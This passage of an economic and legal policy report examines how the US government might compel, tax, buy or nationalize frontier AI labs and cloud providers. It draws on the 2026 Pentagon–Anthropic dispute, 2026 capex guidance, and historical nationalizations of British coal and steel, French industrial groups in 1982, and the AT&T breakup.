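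A lapse would probably be short. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot sign new priority contracts, but they can arguably keep placing orders under some existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A lapse might therefore have little effect on a government that already had a large priority contract for cloud computing.

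A House bill would renew the Act until September 2031 but let the president use priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service, a House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August. The new condition might not constrain a president much, since presidents often declare national emergencies.

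### The threat against Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the Pentagon would use the Act unless the company accepted its terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Hegseth wanted the military to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. The Associated Press reported that some experts thought using the Act this way would be unprecedented.

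Rozenshtein argues that the law depends on what the government demanded. If it wanted the same model without the contractual limits, it could say it was ordering an existing product on different terms, and the broad wording of the allocation power would help it. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the product and that it sold no version without them. If the government wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude, that would look much more like an order for a new product. Federal agencies have claimed that the Act covers products a company does not normally make. Baker thinks Congress would have had to say so clearly, and the Supreme Court has recently been skeptical of agencies that find vast powers in vague laws.

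Forced retraining could also raise free speech issues if courts treat decisions about how to train a model as editorial choices. The government, for its part, could point to the Act's definition of services, which includes developing critical technology. Because refusing a formal order can be a crime, Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to obey any such order under protest and immediately ask a court to block it.

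No court ruled on these questions. Lawfare reported that by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat and turned to labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk and banning it from government work. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim had objected to using the Act this way, and Warren warned that doing so would destroy bipartisan support for the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

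By the same reasoning, the government could more easily compel a hyperscaler than Anthropic to fill some orders. AWS already rents AI servers to anyone who can pay, so an order for capacity on its existing machines would be for a standard product. An order to build a data center that Amazon had not planned would be at least as hard to defend as forced retraining. Even if a court upheld that order, Amazon would be performing a contract, and the customer would have to pay for the work.

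### Seizing a company

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The steelmakers sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for them in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave it to Truman. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it.

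Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become more influential than Black's. Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes. A president who seized OpenAI by executive order would therefore be in a weak position, even in an emergency.

A president today would also have fewer statutes to cite than Truman had. In 1952, the Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, although the government admitted that it had not met the conditions for using it. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let that power expire the following year. A section of the Military Selective Service Act still lets the president take over a plant if its operator refuses to fill certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote it with factories in mind, and it is unclear whether a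 data center would count. Even if one did, the president could take only the data center and not the parent company's advertising income.

Congress could pass a new law authorizing a takeover, but the Constitution would still require just compensation. Courts usually set this at market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. They measure what the owner loses rather than what the government gains, and they try to ignore price changes caused by the planned seizure. A government should therefore not be able to get a lab cheaply by threatening it first. In practice, courts would find it hard to tell how much of a fall in an AI company's share price came from the threat and how much from other causes, such as a disappointing model.

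Seizing cash would be pointless because the government must compensate the owner for what it takes. If it took $10 billion from Alphabet's bank account, it would owe Alphabet $10 billion. It could take a data center, but it would have to pay what the data center was worth.

A hyperscaler that trusted the courts to award full market value would have little reason to stop building for fear of seizure. It might still worry about slow payment, or about a low price if the government acted during a slump.

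The labs' suppliers have less protection. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused to compensate a company that lost a contract for cheap steel plate when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire 1918 output. The court held that the government had taken the steel but not the contract. If the state moved Anthropic's models and staff into a new agency, Google might likewise have no claim against the Treasury for the lost payments for computing power. It would have to collect from what was left of Anthropic, including any compensation the company received.

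### The purchase price

Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its listing price. OpenAI has no stock market price, but investors valued it at $500 billion in an October 2025 share sale. If OpenAI is now worth between those two figures, buying both labs would cost $2–3 trillion. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were together worth about $11.5 trillion at the end of 2025. Their share prices have moved since, but they would still cost several times as much as the labs.

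The federal government spent about $7 trillion in fiscal year 2025. At these prices, buying the two labs would cost 29% to 43% of that, and buying the four hyperscalers would cost about as much as the government spends in 20 months.

The government would presumably borrow the money. At an illustrative interest rate of 4.5%, borrowing $11.5 trillion would cost about $518 billion a year. The four companies' operating cash flow is about $700 billion a year, based on Amazon's past twelve months and the latest quarter for the others. After paying interest, the state would have about $180 billion left, roughly a quarter of what the companies plan to spend on capex in 2026, so it would have to borrow more to keep building at the same pace.

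The hyperscalers would receive part of the compensation for the labs. Amazon's holding in Anthropic would be worth about $289 billion at the listing price if it converted all its loans, and Alphabet's could be worth up to $225 billion. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, a stake worth $135 billion at that month's price, though later share sales have probably reduced its percentage. Together, the three companies could receive as much as $650 billion before tax, not far below what all four hyperscalers plan to spend on capex in 2026.

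A fully compensated takeover of the labs could therefore leave the hyperscalers with more cash for data centers. The payment to Amazon alone would be almost seven times its free cash flow shortfall over the past twelve months. Amazon could spend the money on chips or return it to shareholders. But it would no longer gain from Anthropic's growth, which has been one of its reasons for supplying the company.

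### Taxing profits or data centers

A tax is the most direct way to reach big tech's cash flows. Congress can tax profits without compensating anyone. The revenue goes to the Treasury, which could use it to buy compute if Congress agreed. Senator Sanders's levy is also a tax in form, but companies would pay it in shares.

Even a very heavy profits tax would raise less than the companies plan to spend on capex. Their combined operating income was about $128 billion in the third quarter, or $510 billion annualized, while their 2026 capex plans total $720–740 billion. Adding ten percentage points to the tax rate would raise at most about $51 billion a year.

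How much such a tax would discourage building depends on what companies can deduct. A 2025 law lets them deduct the full cost of most equipment, including servers, from their taxable profits in the year they buy it. Suppose a company buys a server for $100 and gets $110 back a year later, a return of 10%. With a 21% tax, the deduction saves the company $21, so the server costs $79 after tax. The company keeps $86.90 of the $110, which is still a 10% return. With a 50% tax, the server would cost $50 and bring in $55, again a 10% return. The return stays the same because the government in effect pays the same share of the cost as it takes of the proceeds.

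This works only for a company with enough other profits to use the deduction. Alphabet can deduct the cost of its servers from its search income, while a young cloud company with no profits would have to wait. Companies deduct the cost of buildings over many years, so a higher tax rate would make buildings less attractive investments. A heavier tax on search or advertising would also leave less cash to build with, even if each new server were as profitable as before.

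The deduction also means that a profits tax raises the least while companies are building the most, as Amazon's small tax bill suggests.

A yearly tax on data centers would more directly discourage building them. A tax of 2% of the purchase price each year would add about 12% to the cost of a server that lasted six years. Companies could avoid it by building abroad. The tax might also be subject to the Constitution's rule that "direct" taxes, including those on land and buildings, must be divided among the states in proportion to their populations. The rate would then have to be much lower in a state with many data centers and few people than in a populous state with hardly any data centers. Congress could probably avoid this problem by taxing sales of computing power instead.

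### Buying compute for years ahead

Under a long-term purchase contract, the government would promise to rent a set amount of computing power for, say, ten years. A hyperscaler could borrow against the contract, much as suppliers now do with the labs' minimum commitments. Of all these measures, a purchase contract would give a hyperscaler the strongest reason to build, because it would add a customer without taking anything from the company.

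It would also be expensive. Matching Anthropic's commitments alone would cost about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030. Taxpayers would provide the money, so the hyperscaler would keep its advertising income.

Federal agencies would also struggle to make such promises, because they generally cannot commit money that Congress has not yet approved. Under the stopgap law in the Congressional Record, with few exceptions, agencies cannot use its funding to start projects that had no money in fiscal year 2026, and the Pentagon cannot use it to increase production rates. A new computing contract might therefore have to wait for a full budget. Congress could solve the problem by approving several years of payments in advance, or by guaranteeing a lab's existing contracts, which would cost the Treasury money only if the lab failed to pay.

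### Special shares

A state can also influence investment through a golden share, which gives it special voting rights without a large financial stake. When the Japanese steelmaker Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, it promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028. The US government received a golden share that lets it block certain decisions, including cuts to the promised investment.

Of the powers in the table, a golden share comes closest to controlling the decision to keep investing while leaving the company in private hands. But Nippon Steel accepted one in exchange for approval of a merger, and Amazon needs no such approval to keep owning AWS. If Congress forced Amazon to issue a golden share, its shareholders could argue in court that the government had taken part of their property and owed them compensation.

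A veto also works only on plans that already exist. The government could stop Amazon from cancelling a data center it had promised to build, but could not use the veto to make it propose another. To do that, the government would need enough votes to choose the board. It could not always buy these on the stock market, because Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta and the founders of Alphabet hold most of the votes at that company.

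If the state gained control, it could direct all of the company's cash into chips. Other shareholders would expect lower profits and might sell, making it harder for the company to raise money by issuing shares, a method Alphabet now uses. A state veto over cuts to planned spending would probably worry investors less, but managers who knew they could not reverse a plan might promise less spending in the first place.

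### Could compelled supply replace a takeover?

A government that can place priority orders may not need to own the hyperscalers. It could nationalize OpenAI, place priority orders for as many machines as the lab needed, and let Amazon and Google keep running their data centers. It would then avoid making an $11.5 trillion purchase and having to manage Amazon's online store.

This argument is convincing for a single large training run. The hyperscalers already have the machines, and those they ordered in 2026 will keep arriving in 2027. The state would pay them their usual prices, and since demand exceeds supply, its orders would mostly hurt the customers who had to wait.

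The argument is much weaker for a government that wants to lead in AI for many years. Suppose a state lab started with OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute, 10–15% by Epoch AI's estimate, and its needs quadrupled every year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has. If the five largest owners, which hold 71% of the world's AI compute, stopped adding machines, the lab would need everything they owned within 13 to 17 months, leaving none for Google's search engine or anyone else's models. Servers also wear out. Redirecting existing machines would meet the lab's needs for a year or so, after which someone would have to pay for new ones.

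The hyperscalers might well keep building under priority orders, as long as they expected the government to keep paying market prices. But each order would make their capacity a little less valuable to private customers, who want to know that the servers they rent will be available. If the government used its allocation power to set low prices, or took so much capacity that private customers left, Amazon could obey every order and still not start the next data center. The government would then have to pay for that data center itself or persuade Congress to take over the company.

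## Events of 2026: how spending responded to shocks

No government nationalized a frontier lab in 2026, but three events resembled parts of a government takeover. The Pentagon tried to cut Anthropic off from its business partners. Politicians proposed that the state take shares in the labs. A newspaper then reported that OpenAI's revenue was far below the figure investors had been using. At the end of October, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had higher spending plans than in January. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast twice, both times for reasons unrelated to politics or the labs' revenue.

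The table shows the events alongside each company's planned 2026 capex, in billions of dollars. Fitzgerald compiled the January, July and October figures. Microsoft's April forecast comes from SiliconANGLE (2026).

| Date | Event | Alphabet | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Company guidance | 175–185 | 140+ (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 200 | 115–135 |
| February 27 | Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk | | | | |
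| April 29 | Microsoft's forecast | | 190 | | |
| June | Proposals for state stakes | | | | |
| July | Company guidance | 195–205 | 175 | 220 | 130–145 |
| October 8 | Report on OpenAI's revenue | | | | |
| Late October | Company guidance | 195–205 | 170 | 220 | 135–145 |

The three companies that gave guidance in January raised their combined spending plans from $490–520 billion to $550–570 billion. Higher prices may account for some of the increase. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its April forecast to higher prices for memory chips and other components. Without that $25 billion, the forecast was still about $10 billion above the $154.6 billion that analysts had expected.

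### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies from hostile countries. He also told the Pentagon to bar its suppliers and the firms working with them from doing business with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

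Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, a company they have invested in and rent machines to. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) warned that the consequences for Anthropic could be disastrous. For suppliers, the order was in one way a harsher threat than nationalization, because it would have forbidden Amazon to rent machines to Anthropic, while a government that owned Anthropic would want Amazon to keep doing so.

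The threat narrowed within days. Anthropic replied that the label could legally cover only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. Legal scholars quoted in *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) said that the Pentagon could not stop its contractors from investing in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that when the formal notice arrived in early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it applied only where customers used Claude as a direct part of their military contracts.

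Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep offering Claude to every customer except the Pentagon despite the label, according to ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Google said it would also keep offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On March 26, federal judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the label and the wider federal ban. She found that the government had acted in retaliation and probably unlawfully (365i, 2026).

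Anthropic's backers gave it little public support. Semafor's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth. Anthropic is the largest user of Amazon's Trainium AI chips, so Amazon had a lot to lose. One investor told Semafor that speaking up might make matters worse.

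The big tech companies kept investing in Anthropic, though. Google bought about $10 billion of its shares in March. In April, Google's large computing contract with Anthropic began, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in the lab and supply it with computing for ten years. In the April-to-June quarter, Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment because the lab's valuation had risen, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026).

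The companies may have begun negotiating before the dispute, so these deals show only that the label did not prevent them. Amazon announced its deal after the court had blocked the label. Much of the promised money depended on Anthropic reaching later targets, which limited what Google and Amazon would lose if the government did lasting damage to the company.

The loss of business customers could have been a bigger worry, because sales to businesses made up about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Some investors feared that companies would avoid Claude so that the administration wouldn't target them, according to ARY News' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*. But Anthropic kept growing, and its annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) reached $65 billion by the end of July. The dispute therefore doesn't show how Amazon or Google would respond if a government's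 actions made sales collapse at a lab that rents their computing power.

The dispute also involved only one lab. If customers had abandoned Claude, many would have moved to OpenAI or Google, which need similar machines. Amazon had a stake in that outcome too, as VentureBeat noted its large new investment in OpenAI around the time of the dispute. A takeover of both stand-alone labs would leave suppliers with fewer other customers, mainly the labs inside Google, Meta and SpaceX, companies that own many of the machines they use.

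### Proposals for state stakes in June

On June 5, Trump said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The same month, Senator Sanders proposed his bill for half of every large AI business.

Investors still put new money into a company that the bill would have split up. Alphabet announced in June that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Some of the buyers may have committed their money before the bill appeared.

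Alphabet then raised its capex guidance sharply in July, and its shares fell more than 3% in late trading. 东方财富网's *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价？* (2026) attributed the fall to worries about how long the spending would take to pay off. Amazon's and Meta's guidance was also higher in July than in January, although they may have made some of those increases before June.

Microsoft's capex forecast fell from $190 billion to $175 billion in July because of an accounting change. Microsoft (2026) told investors that it now expected its data centers to last 25 years instead of 15. The company counts a lease towards capex, as a finance lease, when it covers most of the asset's expected life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases would fall outside its capex figure. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said its investment plans for 2026 were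 otherwise unchanged.

The June proposals are weak evidence of how spending would respond to a seizure. The administration's plan was voluntary. OpenAI would have donated shares, and Anthropic was not in talks. The Sanders bill was much closer to a seizure, but it had no cosponsors. Wilkins reports in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March that nationalization "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". If hyperscalers and their investors agreed with him, their plans show how they spend when they think a takeover is unlikely. They might react very differently to a bill that was about to pass.

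### The October report on OpenAI's revenue

On October 8, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion. Earlier reports had put it at $68 billion. Wheatley (2026) explains in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* that most of the gap came from different definitions of revenue. The higher figure included all of OpenAI's sales through partners, to make it comparable with Anthropic's, while the lower one was net revenue.

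OpenAI's revenue figure was a quarter lower because it excludes the share of gross sales that partners keep, not because the company had lost customers. OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue had grown 77% during the third quarter. The lower figure is probably a better guide to what it can spend on computing power. OpenAI's signed compute contracts equal nearly 15 years of revenue at that figure, compared with about 11 years at $68 billion a year.

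Shares in OpenAI's suppliers fell that day. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, lost 8%, Oracle lost 5.5%, Broadcom and AMD each lost about 4%, and Nvidia lost 2.9%. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 1.25%. *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差，AI板块遭重创* reports larger falls at two makers of optical parts for data centers, with Applied Optoelectronics down 13% and Coherent down nearly 10%.

This suggests that investors were doing more than revaluing OpenAI's contracts. Oracle has about $300 billion of contracts with OpenAI, yet its shares fell much less than those of the optical companies and only slightly more than Intel's, which lost 5.3%. Many investors probably treated OpenAI's sales as a sign of demand for AI in general and sold whatever would suffer most if the building boom ended.

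Other news may have added to the selling. Wheatley notes that the Nasdaq and the broader S&P 500 index had both opened lower before the report appeared. 鲍 reports that two days earlier, the research firm New Constructs had called Anthropic's planned listing the most ridiculous of 2026 and valued the company at only about $150 billion. The alarm faded a little by the next morning, when technology futures, which are bets on future share prices, recovered, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026).

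Cape Fear Advisors searched the filings that seven affected suppliers made on October 8 and 9 and found no mention of OpenAI. Only two of the seven had filed anything on the day of the report, and those filings concerned routine matters such as a change of officer. So none announced a cut in a filing, but two days is too short for a company to redesign its building program. Oracle and CoreWeave are more exposed to the labs than the four hyperscalers, so their later orders would be a better test than their share prices that week.

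The hyperscalers' reports in late October show the response over a somewhat longer period. Alphabet and Amazon left their guidance unchanged, while Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion, but that cut needs to be considered separately.

### Microsoft's October cut

Microsoft lowered its 2026 capex forecast to $170 billion after some contracts for AI chips from outside suppliers slipped into the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). Microsoft expected capex growth to speed up as the delayed capacity arrived. Its customers still wanted more computing capacity than it could supply, so the cut is weak evidence that Microsoft was worried about OpenAI or the government.

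Smaller companies were hurt when Microsoft's third-quarter capex came in $5.5 billion below Wall Street's expectations. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which all rent out AI chips, fell, as Scott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's (NASDAQ*. In November, Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with such suppliers, and IREN pushed a target of more than $4 billion in annualized AI cloud revenue into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). CoreWeave and Nebius shares had fallen three weeks earlier over OpenAI's revenue. These companies are exposed to both the labs' sales and the hyperscalers' building schedules, so a fall in their shares is hard to interpret unless the cause is clear.

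Alphabet's shares did worse than Oracle's, dropping more than 11% in late trading on October 28 and erasing over $280 billion of market value. Google Search had grown 12% when analysts expected 15%, and Alphabet's free cash flow was negative for a second quarter. Gerut quotes one analyst who feared that AI was eating into the search business. Disappointing search growth and a lower share price threaten Alphabet more directly than a dispute between the Pentagon and one of Alphabet's data-center tenants, because the company pays for data centers partly with search profits and partly with new shares.

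Even so, Alphabet could sell shares to buy the chips after a fall of this size. To raise as much as it did in its June sale at a price 11% lower, it would have to issue about 12% more shares, which would leave existing shareholders owning slightly less of the company.

### Threats to labs and doubts about their revenue

In 2026, threats to one lab did not lead the hyperscalers to spend less, but doubts about a lab's revenue quickly pushed down its suppliers' shares. This makes sense if suppliers care more about a lab's ability to pay than about threats against it. If so, a takeover that drove away the lab's customers would worry them more than one that left its sales intact, unless the Treasury guaranteed the lab's rent for computing power.

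But one half of the pattern concerns spending and the other concerns share prices. The October report did not reduce the four companies' spending plans either. There are also too few events to separate the effect of the threats from that of booming demand. Amazon might have raised its guidance by even more than $20 billion if the Pentagon had left Anthropic alone.

Demand from customers other than frontier labs gave Microsoft another reason to keep building. In July, it said these customers had provided nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the past fiscal year and all the growth in its backlog between April and June. Excluding OpenAI, the backlog had grown 25% in a year, though Anthropic accounted for some of that. This growth is healthier than the face value of the labs' contracts suggests, and it makes Microsoft less likely to stop building because of trouble at a single lab.

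Hyperscalers could still slow their spending quickly. In July, an analyst asked how Microsoft would cope if the industry built too much. Hood said that most of Microsoft's capex went on processors with fairly short lead times, so it could slow its purchases. It could also delay buildings, or finish them and wait to install the chips.

By October, guidance for 2026 was unlikely to show such a slowdown, because the four companies had already spent more than $515 billion and had probably ordered most of the equipment due by the end of December. They had more room to change their plans for 2027, and they still planned to spend more that year. Gerut reports that Alphabet's capex is expected to rise from about $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027.

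## Historical cases: taking over one part of a larger business

The hyperscalers drew up their plans for 2027 while a takeover still looked unlikely, so those plans may not show how the companies would act after one. When Britain in the 1940s and France in the 1980s nationalized businesses, the owners mostly put their compensation into other businesses, and the state had to find the money for new investment. The closest case of a research laboratory losing the steady income of another business is the 1984 breakup of the American telephone company AT&T, although that was not a nationalization. The laboratory's budget held up for years, but its long-term research eventually shrank.

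### British coal, 1947

Britain's Labour government nationalized the coal mines but not the companies that owned them. In July 1946, Parliament passed an act that created a National Coal Board and, with some exceptions, barred anyone else from mining coal (UK Parliament, 1946). The act transferred the industry's assets and various rights and liabilities to the Board (Townshend-Rose, *The Process of Nationalization*). The mining companies kept their shareholders, their cash and some of their other businesses. Powell Duffryn, a large mining company in South Wales, still made boilers and radiators, for example.

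Many companies also owned businesses closely tied to their mines, such as coke ovens and brickworks. Hansard (1946), the record of debates in Parliament, shows that the government agreed to value each company's mines and subsidiaries together, at market price. Valuers would then divide the total between the two. This helped owners whose mines and coke ovens were worth more together than apart.

Arbitration set the compensation for the mining assets at £164.7 million (Hansard, 1950). The former owners eventually received £49.8 million in cash and £262 million in government bonds (Hansard, 1970). Much of the difference, about £147 million, presumably paid for the subsidiaries, in which case the businesses around the mines cost the state almost as much as the mines.

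The government did not finish paying the owners until 1956–57, but it paid them £63.2 million in interest while they waited. A hyperscaler that waited ten years to be paid for its lab shares could not use that money for the next round of data centers, though it could probably borrow against what it was owed.

*The story behind Powell Duffryn*, a World Socialist Movement polemic against this kind of nationalization, quotes J. W. Grove's 1962 survey of government and industry in Britain on what the owners did with the money. Some companies became investment trusts, which hold shares in other firms, while others bought or started businesses where they could use their existing skills. Thomas Tilling, which had lost its bus companies to the state in a separate takeover, bought stakes in about 25 companies, in industries from glass to book publishing.

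None of these companies could simply put the money back into British coal mining, because the act gave that business to the Board. A labs-only takeover would leave Amazon free to build data centers, and Google and Meta free to train AI models, so their compensation might stay in AI. But if the law also gave the state's lab the sole right to train frontier models, the hyperscalers' position would be closer to that of the coal companies, and they would have a stronger reason to invest elsewhere.

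The National Coal Mining Museum's *By the People* (2024) also describes how the mine owners had invested little during the two world wars and the Depression. They had even less reason to invest in 1946, when they knew they were about to lose the mines. This was one of the problems the government considered when it decided that November to complete the takeover in six weeks. A long gap between announcing and completing the takeover of an AI lab could similarly discourage investment by anyone building data centers for it.

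The Board's *Plan for Coal*, published in 1950, called for £635 million of investment over 15 years, about twice what the owners received in compensation. The money came from the Board's own income and from government loans. Until 1965, the Board also had to reimburse the government for the owners' compensation, so coal sales had to help pay for both buying and modernizing the mines.

If the government bought Anthropic for $1.5 trillion with money borrowed at 4.5%, the interest would be $67.5 billion a year, about as much as the lab's entire revenue at its third-quarter pace. Under the same rule, the lab would have almost nothing left for computing power unless taxpayers covered the interest or its sales kept growing.

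### British steel, 1951 and 1967

The UK Parliament's *Iron and Steel Act 1949* (1949) transferred steel companies' shares and other securities to a state corporation. This gave the state the whole of each company, including its cash, staff and subsidiaries. Compensation went to the shareholders instead of the companies, and the shareholders could invest it as they liked.

This method made it easy to identify what the state was taking, but it also took in businesses that had little to do with making steel. Dorman Long was the country's largest producer of steel ingots, but it also accounted for about a quarter of Britain's structural engineering industry, which builds bridges and the steel frames of buildings. In 1949, the company asked to split itself so that its engineering and chemical businesses, about a third of the company, could stay private.

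In the Ministry of Supply's *Iron and Steel Bill* (1949), the minister, George Strauss, set out the arguments for his colleagues. Dorman Long had moved into engineering in the 1920s and 1930s to secure buyers for its steel. It had never built a bridge before it bid for the Sydney Harbour Bridge, and it wanted the contract mainly to keep its mills busy. Amazon has a similar reason for backing Anthropic.

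Strauss thought a state-owned steel industry would have less need for these guaranteed buyers. Foreign customers might also distrust a bridge-builder owned by the British government. But splitting the company would damage an organization that worked well, and keeping it whole would give the state influence over the price and design of much construction. At the end of the memorandum (Ministry of Supply, 1949), he called the arguments "nicely balanced" but leaned towards refusing the split.

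The government refused Dorman Long's plan, which in its view failed its stated test for separating two parts of a company. The parts had to be independent of each other and each able to survive alone, and there had to be good economic reasons for separating them. The government cited this test again in Hansard (1950). Alphabet might fail it too, because Google search runs on the same pool of machines as Google DeepMind.

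The steel act also guarded against companies moving valuable assets out of reach before the takeover. Strauss described its "complex provisions" for keeping each company reasonably close to what it had been in October 1948. The 2026 Sanders bill has no terms this clear.

Dorman Long was among the companies that passed to the state on February 15, 1951 (Hansard, 1951). Labour lost power that October, and the new Conservative government wanted to undo the takeover. It complained that a state steel corporation now had to control and finance bridge-building and chemical businesses in Britain and abroad (Hansard, *Iron and Steel Industry Government Policy*). It planned an agency to sell the companies and a new supervisory board for steel that would have no role in these other businesses. The government found buyers for most of the companies, but not for the large steelmaker Richard Thomas and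 Baldwins.

The first period of state ownership was too brief to show much about investment. A second Labour government nationalized about 90% of British steelmaking in 1967, combining the 14 main producers into the British Steel Corporation, according to Tata Steel's *History of British Steel*. In 1973, the corporation began a ten-year, £3 billion investment plan, which the government had to approve. Demand then fell, and the corporation abandoned much of the plan before the decade ended.

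The corporation also owned the engineering businesses again. In April 1972, it put its constructional engineering into a separate company, Redpath Dorman Long, and hoped to bring in private investors (Hansard, 1972). This moved it towards the kind of split Strauss had rejected 23 years earlier. A government that took over all of Alphabet to get its data centers might likewise spend decades deciding what to do with its other businesses, such as YouTube.

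### France, 1982

Of these cases, France nationalized at the highest corporate level, taking the parent companies of entire groups. According to a member of the Assemblée nationale (1982), the law parliament passed in December 1981 covered five industrial groups, 36 banks and two financial companies. The industrial groups included Saint-Gobain, which made glass and pipes, and Thomson-Brandt, an electronics maker.

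The parties of the left had argued for years about how much of each group to nationalize. In 1977, the Communists wanted to nationalize the subsidiaries by law as well, while the Socialists wanted to take only the parent companies. The two parties failed to agree, and the dispute helped break up their alliance. After François Mitterrand won the presidency in 1981, the government followed the Socialist approach. The state bought all the shares of Saint-Gobain's parent company, which gave it control of the group's cash and subsidiaries without having to list the subsidiaries or buy out their minority shareholders.

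Opponents challenged the law before France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel. Its *Décision n° 81-132 DC du 16 janvier 1982* accepted the nationalizations in principle but rejected seven of the law's 51 articles, including the ones on compensation. The government had planned to base compensation on a formula combining each company's past share price, assets and profits. The court objected that the formula left out the assets and profits of subsidiaries and made too little allowance for inflation. It also objected to shareholders losing their dividends for 1981.

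The government rewrote the formula to use more recent share prices plus 14%, and forced the new bill through the lower house without a vote. A state that took a parent company therefore had to pay for the value of its subsidiaries. For a company like Alphabet, a valuation based only on the parent's own accounts would leave out most of the business.

The French Senate, where the right had a majority, had warned about the cost, and a report to it listed the later costs of a larger public sector separately from compensation. Those later costs came quickly because several of the industrial groups were losing money. The state gave them new capital from its budget, and the banks, most of which it now owned, lent them more. In 1983, parliament created a type of security that let public companies raise money from private investors without giving them votes.

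Saint-Gobain is the most interesting of these companies for AI. Before the takeover, it had used income from its older glass and pipe businesses to enter computing, buying large stakes in the French computer maker Bull and the Italian company Olivetti. After the takeover, the government made Saint-Gobain leave computing and concentrated public support on Bull. The state thus chose to fund computing more directly instead of through Saint-Gobain's other businesses.

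The French state could move businesses around like this because it owned the parent companies. In 1983, it also approved a deal in which Thomson gave up its telephone equipment business to CGE, another nationalized group. A government that owned only OpenAI and Anthropic could merge the two labs, but it could not order Google to fund the merged lab with money from its search business.

After the right won the 1986 election, France began selling the groups, starting with Saint-Gobain, which the state had owned for less than five years. That was long enough to reorganize French electronics, but it is shorter than the working life of many AI servers.

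### Bell Labs and the breakup of AT&T

Before 1984, AT&T owned most of America's telephone system. Its 22 local operating companies served homes and offices, its Long Lines division carried long-distance calls, and its subsidiary Western Electric made the equipment. Bell Labs did research and development for all of them. Its scientists invented the transistor and won several Nobel Prizes.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Effect of Deregulation and Divestiture on Research* lists who paid for Bell Labs in 1982. Western Electric provided 54% of the lab's budget for the design of specific products and another 3% for government work. The local telephone companies paid 11% for computer systems. The remaining 32% came from AT&T's headquarters and covered research and systems engineering, which means planning how the whole network should work.

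Most of that last portion came from telephone customers through the license contract. Each local company paid AT&T up to 2.5% of its revenue for technical and administrative services, and AT&T spent about 30% of that money on research and systems engineering. Bolter and McConnaughey put the local companies' total contribution to this research and engineering in 1982 at $464.5 million.

The companies could not withdraw from the arrangement or choose the research projects, though state regulators occasionally refused to let them charge customers for part of the fee. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the arrangement to a tax on telephone calls. The fee gave scientists money they could count on from year to year, even for work that might never help AT&T.

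AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies to settle a lawsuit over its monopoly, and they became seven independent regional firms on January 1, 1984. AT&T kept long distance, Western Electric and Bell Labs, but its license contract with the local companies ended. AT&T received no payment for them because its shareholders were given shares in the new firms.

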